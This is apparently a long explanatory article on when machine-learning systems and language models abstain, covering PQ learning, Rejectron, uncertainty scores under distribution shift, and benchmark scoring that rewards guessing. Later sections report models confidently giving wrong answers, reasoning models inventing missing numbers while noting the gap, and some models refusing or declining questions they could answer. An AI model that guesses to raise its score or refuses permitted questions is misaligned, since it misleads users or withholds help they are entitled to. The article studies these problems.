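In urgent medicine, abstention causes harm mainly through delay. When a program abstains on the brain scan of a patient with a suspected stroke, a specialist down the corridor may need only a few minutes to read it. At night, if the nearest specialist is hours away, the wait can cause permanent damage. If an abstention counts as 5 units of harm by day and 40 by night, the detector in the example reduces the average harm by day but raises it by night, from 4.90 to 5.91. The hospital would do better to use the detector only by day,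 or to make it reject fewer scans at night.

A moving vehicle cannot abstain by doing nothing. It can only slow down or stop, which is fairly safe in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Suppose a car has to decide whether an object ahead is a harmless plastic bag or something solid, and that hitting something solid does 100 units of harm. If stopping does 1 unit of harm, the car should drive on only when the object is at least 99% likely to be a bag. If stopping does 40 units because of the traffic behind, 60% is enough. It would therefore be a poor rule to make the car stop whenever it is unsure, or to forbid it from ever stopping.

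Sometimes a wrong answer is more useful than none. A forecast that is 4 degrees too low for a record-breaking day may still warn a city of dangerous heat.

An average over all patients can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the outside inputs in the worked example all come from one group of patients, whose skin tone was missing from the training pictures. The detector then refers 80% of that group for review but only 5% of everyone else. If a referral costs 5, the group's average cost still falls from 60 to 16 per patient. But if its members live far from a specialist and a referral costs them 70, their average cost rises to 68, and they would have been better off with the unreliable answers.

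A single threshold can also produce more wrong answers for some groups than for others. Grother shows that, at a fixed threshold, one face-recognition algorithm's false match rate for men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana. A stricter threshold for everyone would reduce false matches among the men born in Ghana, but it would also reject more true matches in both groups.

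Kalai and Kanade note that abstaining can reduce errors for marginal groups or be unfair to them, and that it should not become an excuse for failing to collect representative data. In the clinic example, suppose that adding training pictures from the missing group brought its error and referral rates down to everyone else's. With referrals at 70 points each, the group's average penalty would fall from 68 to 5.4 points per patient, far lower than either forced answering or the detector could achieve without those pictures.

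## What a model allowed to abstain can guarantee, and how it can tell when to

The worked example assumed a detector that rejects 80% of inputs from outside the training range. Nobody can guarantee a rate like that without knowing something about those inputs, because a detector that catches blurred photographs may miss inverted ones. Theorists have therefore asked what a model can guarantee when the new inputs may be anything.

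A model that must answer every input cannot guarantee its accuracy outside its training data. Suppose all the training data for a yes-or-no question sit at a single point. At any other input, "yes" and "no" fit the data equally well, so either answer may be wrong. If the new inputs all lie elsewhere, the model's error rate can be 100%. A model that may abstain can answer only at the training point and abstain everywhere else, so it makes no errors whatever the new inputs are.

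### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, developed a general framework for such guarantees, called PQ learning. P is the source of the training inputs, and Q is the source of the new ones, which may differ from P in any way. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. It must then produce a selective classifier, a model paired with a rule for which inputs it answers, that satisfies

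share of P inputs rejected + share of Q inputs answered wrongly ≤ ε

with high probability, for every possible P and Q. A model that rejected everything would make no errors on Q, but it would also reject all of P, so the sum would be 1. The definition puts no limit on rejections from Q because for some Q the model should reject nearly everything.

The simplest useful case is a rule that gives "yes" between two unknown numbers and "no" elsewhere. Suppose a plant's seeds germinate only within a certain range of temperatures. In the training data, seeds failed at 2 and 5 degrees, germinated at 12, 15 and 19, and failed at 28 and 31. The lower limit must lie between 5 and 12 degrees and the upper limit between 19 and 28. The learner answers "yes" from 12 to 19 and "no" up to 5 and from 28 upwards, and it abstains in the two gaps. It makes no errors at any new temperature. With 1,000 training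 temperatures instead of seven, it would abstain on average on only about 0.4% of inputs from the training distribution P.

The problem is harder if the seeds failed at every training temperature. They might still germinate in a narrow range between two neighbouring training temperatures, or beyond the last one. A learner that rejected every input whose answer the data don't determine would reject every temperature not in the training data.

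Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by using the unlabelled new inputs. The learner counts how many of them fall in each gap between training temperatures, rejects any gap that contains more than k, and answers "no" everywhere else. Since the true range fits inside a single gap, the learner makes at most k errors. With 1,000 new temperatures and k = 10, the error rate is at most 1%. If the new temperatures come from the same source as 1,000 training ones, a gap rarely contains more than ten of them, so the learner rejects only about 0.6% on average.

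Without the unlabelled inputs, the learner could not determine which gaps to reject, because all the new temperatures might fall in the one gap where the seeds germinate.

### How Rejectron works

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, extends this method to any class of yes-or-no rules:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, h, on the labelled examples.
2. Search the hypothesis class for a rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining new inputs as possible.
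3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer all inputs not yet rejected.

When the seeds failed at every training temperature, h always answers "no". The rule that disagrees with it most puts the germination range in the gap with the most new temperatures. With ε = 1% and 1,000 new temperatures, Rejectron rejects one gap after another until no remaining gap contains more than ten of them.

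The errors stay low because the true rule is a candidate in step 2. Like h, it agrees with all the training labels. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

Rejectron rejects few inputs from P because it never rejects a training example, and further inputs from P resemble the training examples. Each round also removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

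An ordinary training program can carry out the search in step 2. It receives n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, where n is the number of training examples. It also receives one copy of each remaining new input, labelled with the opposite of h's answer. Because of the repetition, getting one training example wrong adds more errors than the program could avoid on all the new inputs together. The proof assumes that the program always finds the rule with the fewest errors, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee.

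### The rate and its price

The guarantee depends on n and on the complexity of the class, measured by its VC dimension, d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. For the germination rules, d is 2, because they can produce any pair of labels for two temperatures but cannot produce "yes, no, yes" for three temperatures in increasing order.

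Ignoring constants and logarithms, Rejectron can keep errors on Q below ε while rejecting about d/(nε) of P. A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rejections, and the two bounds are equal when ε = √(d/n). Without any shift, ordinary learning has an error of about d/n. With d = 2 and n = 10,000, d/n is 0.02% and √(d/n) is 1.4%. Halving √(d/n) takes four times as many examples, while halving d/n takes twice as many.

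The full theorem is less favourable because it includes the constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most ε* of P and answers at most 2ε* of Q wrongly, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For d = 2 and δ = 5%, the limits are 13% for rejections and 26% for errors with 10,000 examples, and 1.5% and 3.1% with a million. Particular problems can be much easier, as the germination example shows. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better than a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. For a large neural network, d is often greater than the number of examples, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

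Someone must also collect a large batch of new inputs before the model answers any of them. This is impractical when a single patient needs a diagnosis, but it may suit a website that checks each day's uploaded images at night.

A handwriting experiment shows when the batch is needed. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. In one test, half the new images were capitals, and in the other, half were copies of a few letters that the classifier had got wrong, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to reject from the training data alone, had an error rate of 0.81% with capitals and 76.78% with copied mistakes. It handled each image separately, so it could not detect the repetition. A simplified relative of Rejectron, which trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from training images, could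 keep errors low in both tests while rejecting few familiar letters.

The theorem also assumes that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class and is the same for P and Q, so it would not cover a filter for illegal images after a change in the law. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of both P and Q, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P both stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% for η = 1%.

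The model may also reject many of the new inputs. Its rejection rate on Q can exceed its rate on P by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the share of Q one would have to replace to turn it into P. If 30% of the new inputs are unlike anything in P, the model may reject that entire 30%, and if P and Q do not overlap, it may reject every new input.

Another weakness of the definition is that it counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including the rejected ones. A model that rejected 99% of Q and got the other 1% wrong would have an error rate of 1%, even though every answer it gave was wrong.

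### Putting a price on abstention, and stopping partway

Kalai and Kanade avoid the √(d/n) rate by giving abstention a fixed cost, as in Chow's rule, and limiting the total cost on the new inputs. Their algorithm considers every rule in the class that fits the training data and chooses when to abstain so that the largest cost under any of these rules is as small as possible. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the expected cost per new input is at most

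c × (distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

where the distance is again the total variation distance. With d = 2, n = 10,000, c = 0.05 and a distance of 10%, the bound is 0.005 + 0.006 = 0.011. The lower limit of √(d/n) does not apply here because this bound makes no separate promise about rejections from P.

Kalai and Kanade also give a bound for shifts that change only how common different inputs are. If no input is more than k times as common in Q as in P, the first term disappears and the second is multiplied by k. In the earlier example, if some kinds of patient are up to three times as common at a new clinic, the bound becomes 0.018 and does not depend on the penalty for abstaining. They also prove a guarantee for linear regression, but its second term shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√n.

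A self-driving car or a robot makes a sequence of decisions, and each can affect the situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. The learner has recordings of the situations an expert met and the actions they took in a training environment, but only the situations an expert met in a new one. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where expert drivers went, but not how they steered.

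The SeqRejectron algorithm follows one policy that fits the expert's recorded actions. At every step, it compares that policy with a small set of other policies that also fit, called validators, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would require recordings that grow in number with the square of the number of steps, so 1,000 steps would require a million times as many as one step. SeqRejectron doesn't need more recordings as the number of steps grows, if the total penalty for a run stays bounded.

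A symmetry argument explains why a small set of validators is enough. Suppose we draw 99 validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy, so the further policy disagrees before any of the validators at most 1% of the time. A result from game theory extends this from random policies to the worst case, so it also covers the expert's own policy.

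The guarantee covers only the losses before the algorithm stops. This is reasonable for a robot arm that can freeze safely, but it leaves out the danger of stopping a car in the fast lane.

### Confidence, disagreement and distance

Practical systems mostly use a simpler method. They compute a score for each input and abstain when the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The score usually comes from one of three sources:

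- **Softmax confidence**, the probability of the top label, requires no extra computation.
- **Disagreement** is the spread among the answers of several models, usually copies of one network trained from different random starts (an ensemble).
- **Distance** measures how far an input lies from the training examples, usually in terms of the features that the network computes.

Ensembles take a lot of compute because each member must be trained separately. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a way to measure disagreement with less compute, by comparing saved versions of one network from different stages of its training.

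*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared confidence and distance scores on a network that labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. The distance score measured how far a picture's features were from the average features of its predicted class. The table shows how often each score ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with 50% being chance. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the labels.

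| Score | Wrong answer rated more suspicious |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.3% |
| Entropy | 92.3% |
| Distance | 82.2% |
| All three combined | 88.1% |

Adding distance to the other scores made the ranking worse. These results come from one training run and ordinary test photographs, so they do not show which score is best on unfamiliar images. A more refined distance measure might have done better.

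Gogulapati also chose thresholds that limited the error rate among accepted pictures to 5%, with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee requires labelled pictures not used in training. With 1,000 of them, 84.8% of the test pictures could be accepted using the entropy score, and 2.05% of those were wrong. With 250, no threshold on the distance score qualified. The standard for each threshold was strict because the experiment considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Even a threshold with no observed errors needed at least 171 accepted pictures to pass.

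The guarantee holds only if future pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones. PQ learning drops this condition but needs the unlabelled inputs and a hypothesis class that contains the true rule.

### What happens to these scores under shift

A score is useful for abstention if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its right answers before any wrong ones. If a model would be right on a fraction *a* of all inputs, the ideal ranking gives 100% accuracy as long as coverage (the fraction of inputs answered) is at most *a*, and an accuracy of *a* divided by coverage beyond that. With this ranking, a model that is right on 90% of inputs could answer 90% of them without error, and would be 94.7% accurate at 95% coverage.

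Real classifiers fall short of this because some inputs are ambiguous, the model may be too simple, the score may rank answers badly, and the sample used to set the threshold may be small. Imperfect training and distribution shift can widen the gap.

Calibration, which adjusts confidence to match how often the model is right, does little to close the gap. If it lowers one confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 and another from 0.8 to 0.6, their order stays the same, so the model accepts the same inputs at a given coverage. In tests on photographs from 100 classes, dividing the raw scores by a temperature improved calibration but hardly changed the gap, while an ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares the probability itself with a fixed threshold.

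Rabanser and Papernot then tested selective classifiers under three kinds of shift. The first used points arranged in two interlocking crescents, which they sheared, rotated by 30 degrees or moved sideways. The second used CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at increasing severity. The third gave a cancer detector tissue images from a hospital absent from its training data. The classifiers fell further below the ideal as the shift grew stronger, and the paper describes them as becoming "over-confidently wrong".

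This result needs careful reading, because the gap can grow even if the score separates right from wrong answers as well as before. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, both before and after a shift that lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 60%:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs answered | 86.5% | 62.0% |
| Answers that are right | 98.8% | 87.1% |
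| Right answers with ideal ranking at the same coverage | 100% | 96.8% |

The gap grows from 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points only because there are more wrong answers that can pass the threshold, so a wider gap does not prove that the score detects errors less well. But even with the option to abstain, the share of wrong answers the user receives rises from about 1 in 86 to about 1 in 8.

The finding is also compatible with the drift towards the default answer, which tends to lower a classifier's confidence on strange inputs. Average confidence can fall while many wrong answers remain above the threshold. Confidence may also fall on inputs the model would have got right, and rejecting those prevents no errors.

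Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can fail to reveal their errors outside the training data, because they tend to make the same mistake. When Rocha and colleagues tested an ensemble of ReLU networks on the quantity that falls with the square of distance, the members' disagreement at unseen distances was only 9% as large as their error, because they all extrapolated in much the same direction.

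Someone who controls a model can also manipulate its uncertainty. Rabanser's thesis shows that this can hide errors or deny people service while overall accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could make its model uncertain about applicants it does not want to serve, then present each refusal as caution. The proposed defence combines calibration checks with cryptographic proof that the lender is running the model that passed them.

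### Making abstention the default answer

Kang and colleagues, who measured the drift towards the default answer, also found that it can make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs without a separate detector, as long as abstaining is the default.

In one experiment, a network learned to predict the reward for each possible decision about a picture. A right label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. The network chose the option with the highest predicted reward. If a label has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − 4(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than 80%.

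With ten equally common labels, the default prediction for every label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, while the default for abstaining is 0. As an input becomes stranger and the predictions drift towards these values, abstaining becomes the best option. A standard classifier with "abstain" as an extra label would not do this, because abstaining is never the correct label for a training picture and so its default probability is zero.

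Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on four image datasets. Both approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network abstained more often, and its advantage grew because the standard classifier almost never abstained.

The comparison favours the new method because the standard classifier had no confidence threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it too would have abstained more often as its confidence fell. The benchmark that Kang and colleagues used as an upper limit abstained in this way, using confidence adjusted to the new pictures, and it did better than the reward-predicting network. They acknowledge that their method is probably worse than the best existing ones. It is useful because it shows that the choice of training loss can decide whether a network answers or abstains by default.

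The rewards have to suit the mix of labels in the training data. If 90% of a clinic's training pictures show harmless moles, the default reward for "harmless" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 points. This is more than the 0 for abstaining, so a blurred photograph that produced the default predictions would still get the answer "harmless". The penalty for a wrong answer would have to exceed 9 points to make abstention the default. In general, the confidence required for an answer must be higher than the share of the most common label. The method also fails when the network's predictions don't drift toward the default, for example on images that someone has altered to mislead the network.

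### When a distant input has a known answer

Distance scores assume that the training data provide less information about an input the further it is from them. Rocha and colleagues object that being far from the data and being unanswerable are different conditions, and they constructed a case in which one holds without the other.

It reuses their experiment on recovering sin(x² + y²), with training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points (queries) at 2.2 to 4. The answer depends only on the squared distance u = x² + y², which ranges from 1 to 4.84 in the training data. Sine repeats with a period of about 6.28, so a query has the same answer as any point whose u differs from its own by a multiple of that period.

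A query at distance 3 has u = 9, which gives the same answer as u = 2.72, a value inside the training range, because the two differ by one period of 6.28. At distance 2.4, u is 5.76, and no shift by a multiple of 6.28 brings it into that range. The period therefore determines the answer to the more distant query but not to the nearer one. Rocha and colleagues found that the period determined the answer for 56.3% of the queries.

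Distance and disagreement were both higher for the settled queries, when they should have been lower. Settled queries were 1.16 from their nearest training point on average, compared with 0.82 for the others. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled query, the settled one was farther from its nearest training point 69% of the time and caused more disagreement among an ensemble of six networks 67% of the time.

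A detector that rejected all these distant queries would still have been right to stop the networks from answering. The ensemble's error was 4.43 on the queries that the data settle, given the right rule, and 4.21 on the others, although the function's values stay between −1 and 1. A network that has not learned the rule cannot use it to answer the settled queries. The result therefore counts against treating distance from the training data as proof that a question has no known answer, but not against using distance to stop an unreliable model from answering. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments on ordinary images, distance to the nearest training example predicted errors well.

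The 56.3% also depends on knowing that the function repeats, which cannot be learned from the training points alone because they cover only 61% of one period. That knowledge came from the formula-search program, which had the sine on its list of operations. Someone who trusted the program's whole formula could calculate the answer to every query, including the other 43.7%, but without trusting at least the period, they would have no grounds for calling any of the distant queries settled.

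Without the sine on its list, the program returned a wrong formula and gave no warning. A user could still have spotted the mistake by checking how well the formula fitted the training points. Its average squared error was 0.022, compared with about 10⁻³² for the best formula when the sine was available, and 0.022 is far too large for an exact rule and noise-free data. This check would be weaker with real measurements, because random errors of about 0.15 would give even the correct formula an average squared error of roughly 0.022.

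## How scoring rules push language models to guess

Unlike a dog-and-cat classifier, which can't answer "neither", a language model can write "I don't know", but it often fails to do so. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, because PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

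A language model may still guess at a fact missing from its training text, even after developers have trained it to be truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens because developers choose between versions of a model by their test scores, and that most tests reward guessing.

### Why a guess beats a blank

On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has a higher expected score on tests scored this way, because if each question has an answer that would earn the point, at least one answer must have a chance above zero, whatever the test-taker believes. Giving a model a search engine does not change the incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever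 the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues showed the effect in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model twice, first with the questions alone and then with a note telling the model to make its best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare questions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
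| GPT-5-mini, bare questions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the bare questions, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

The second run suggests that o4-mini's lead came from guessing rather than greater knowledge. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Guessing added only 5.8 percentage points to its right answers but 55.9 points to its wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

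### What ten popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a reply that contains a hallucination.

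Programming tests create the same incentive. SWE-bench counts a software problem as solved if the submitted change passes automatic checks. An agent that reports it could not fix the problem gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly while stating 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

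A model that often declines to answer can score much lower on tests that count refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions because of Anthropic's protective policies, not because it is unsure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th, when the testing company Vals AI counted these refusals as failures instead of passing the questions to an older Claude model.

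The survey shows what tests reward, but it can't show how much that reward shaped any particular model. Developers choose their own training rewards, and a company that wanted a more cautious model could reward abstention regardless of how public leaderboards score it. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which chooses the training rewards for its own models.

### Putting the penalty in the question

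The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is above zero when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. The formula is Chow's rule with test points in place of harm. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for a blank answer. If a blank earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

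Many existing tests of hallucination penalize wrong answers without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question itself. They want to add it to the tests developers already compete on, because an extra hallucination test has little influence if the main scores still reward guessing.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because a wrong load limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. When the penalty is hidden, a large one favors models that rarely guess and a small one favors models that often do. Stating the penalty in the question removes this source of dispute, since one model can then do well under any penalty by adjusting how often it answers.

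Some newer tests use only part of this idea. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person or thing and gives one point for each correct fact. Abstaining also earns one point, so answering gives a higher expected score only when a model expects to get more than one fact right. This sets a threshold of about 33%, equivalent to a half-point penalty for each wrong answer, but the question does not include the threshold.

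Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an open rubric has a drawback, because users rarely say how sure they need a model to be. A model might follow a stated confidence threshold perfectly in a test and still guess too often in ordinary conversation, where it has to work out the stakes from the question.

### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether an open rubric would change which version of a model a developer would prefer. They used the SimpleQA questions and four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The plain version of each model answered the question directly. The other version answered twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they were not.

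The first round did not mention scoring. The error rates below follow from the paper's scores with and without a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right, plain | Right, with check | Wrong, plain | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third of those in Claude Opus 4.5. But it also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

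In the second round, each question included the credit for abstaining, which was 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points, corresponding to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The version with the check now scored higher for all four models at all four penalties. The table gives average scores per question at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
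| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Simply stating the penalty helped every model, and Grok 4 gained more from it than from the check.

At a penalty of 0, abstaining can't raise accuracy, so the researchers changed the procedure and had the model choose the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. A model that knows the scoring rules can use a second answer in whichever way they reward, but this improvement came from choosing between answers, not from caution.

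At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, although the model was instructed to answer only when its confidence was above those levels. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

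The experiment involved no training. It shows which version of a model does best under each scoring method, but not whether developers would act on those scores or how a model trained on open rubrics would behave.

### Scores when errors cost points

AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises errors, now counts towards a prominent ranking. It comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis and has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, which models answer without a search engine. Its main score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would score 0. When the test appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

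A penalty for wrong answers can change how models rank. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on accuracy but third on its main score, which includes such a penalty. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) gives each model's "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get fully right. One can estimate the rest from these figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Main score |
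|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |

GPT-5.5's rate of 86% means that when it did not have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. The share of its answers that were wrong was lower, about 39%.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same week that *Nature* published the paper by Kalai and colleagues, so knowing about the incentive had not removed the behaviour. GPT-5.5 came third on AA-Omniscience but led Artificial Analysis's overall index by three points. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the current index, so a model can make up for a poor result on one test with better results on the others.

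The newest models do considerably better. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 68% of all the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the three most accurate models, so it got at most about 66% right and 12% wrong, and it led because it made fewer errors.

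A larger penalty would widen the gap. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 30. All three models in the April table would score below zero. The questions changed somewhat between the two versions of the test, so the improvement over the year is approximate.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) cites the score of 54 as a sign that the best models are still far from consistently reliable. That is a fair conclusion for hard questions answered from memory, but the score is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where questions are often easier and many chatbots can search the web.

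A low hallucination rate alone can also be misleading. In an earlier ranking from 2026 by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small cannot answer most of these questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them. It would seldom give a user either a wrong answer or a useful one. The main score avoids this problem because declining earns no points.

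Older tests are starting to change too. Artificial Analysis now includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline to answer, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning models

Every question in SimpleQA has a known answer, but users also ask questions that nobody could answer from the information given. For example, a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight.

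*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack necessary details, as in the dog's case. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion, or have no known answer. *AbstentionBench* measured how often each model abstained when it should have, counting any reply that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem as an abstention.

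The models' abstention scores were close to perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on a medical set with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, with the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models abstaining about equally well on average.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. The researchers had removed the background information from the mathematics problems, leaving only the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing numbers. Some wrote in their reasoning that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on solvable problems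 but generally reduced abstention further.

Scoring may explain part of this. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding each answer that a program can verify as correct, so a model gets no reward for recognising that a problem has no solution. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The final stage, which used rewards of this kind, made the model abstain less often. This is more direct evidence than the survey of tests because it compares the same model before and after training with these rewards, but it comes from only one family of models.

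The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The researchers used a small language model to identify abstentions, and it agreed with human judges in 88% of cases. A carefully written instruction increased abstention, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improved the models' grasp of uncertainty.

### How a model chooses between answering and abstaining

A model may detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

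Nguyen and colleagues examined the token scores that a model computes before writing its first word. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "insufficient evidence". A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

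When one answerable and one unanswerable question were paired at random, the difference was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. But the difference was still positive for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions across models, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

Each token score is a sum of contributions from many components in successive layers of the network, so the researchers could trace which components produced the lean towards answering. They attached an adjustable control to each component and trained the controls to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the controls towards fully on in one run and fully off in another. Only the components whose controls resisted this push mattered to the choice, and they made up about 5% of the total in a typical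 model.

Components in the earlier layers built up a tendency to answer. The components that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse it. Even when the researchers multiplied the output of these later components by 1,000, the models gave almost as many unsupported answers as before.

Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small additional network on the outputs of these components to decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so the models had also been declining many questions they could have answered. Nguyen and colleagues located the faulty choice inside the model but did not test whether scoring rules caused it.

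### Declining questions that a model can answer

More abstention is not always better. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller commercial models 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed premises and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and every question had a definite answer. The researchers then repeated the questions with "Unknown" as a third option. The table shows averages over the three models.

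| Options | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false | 79.4% | 20.6% | – |
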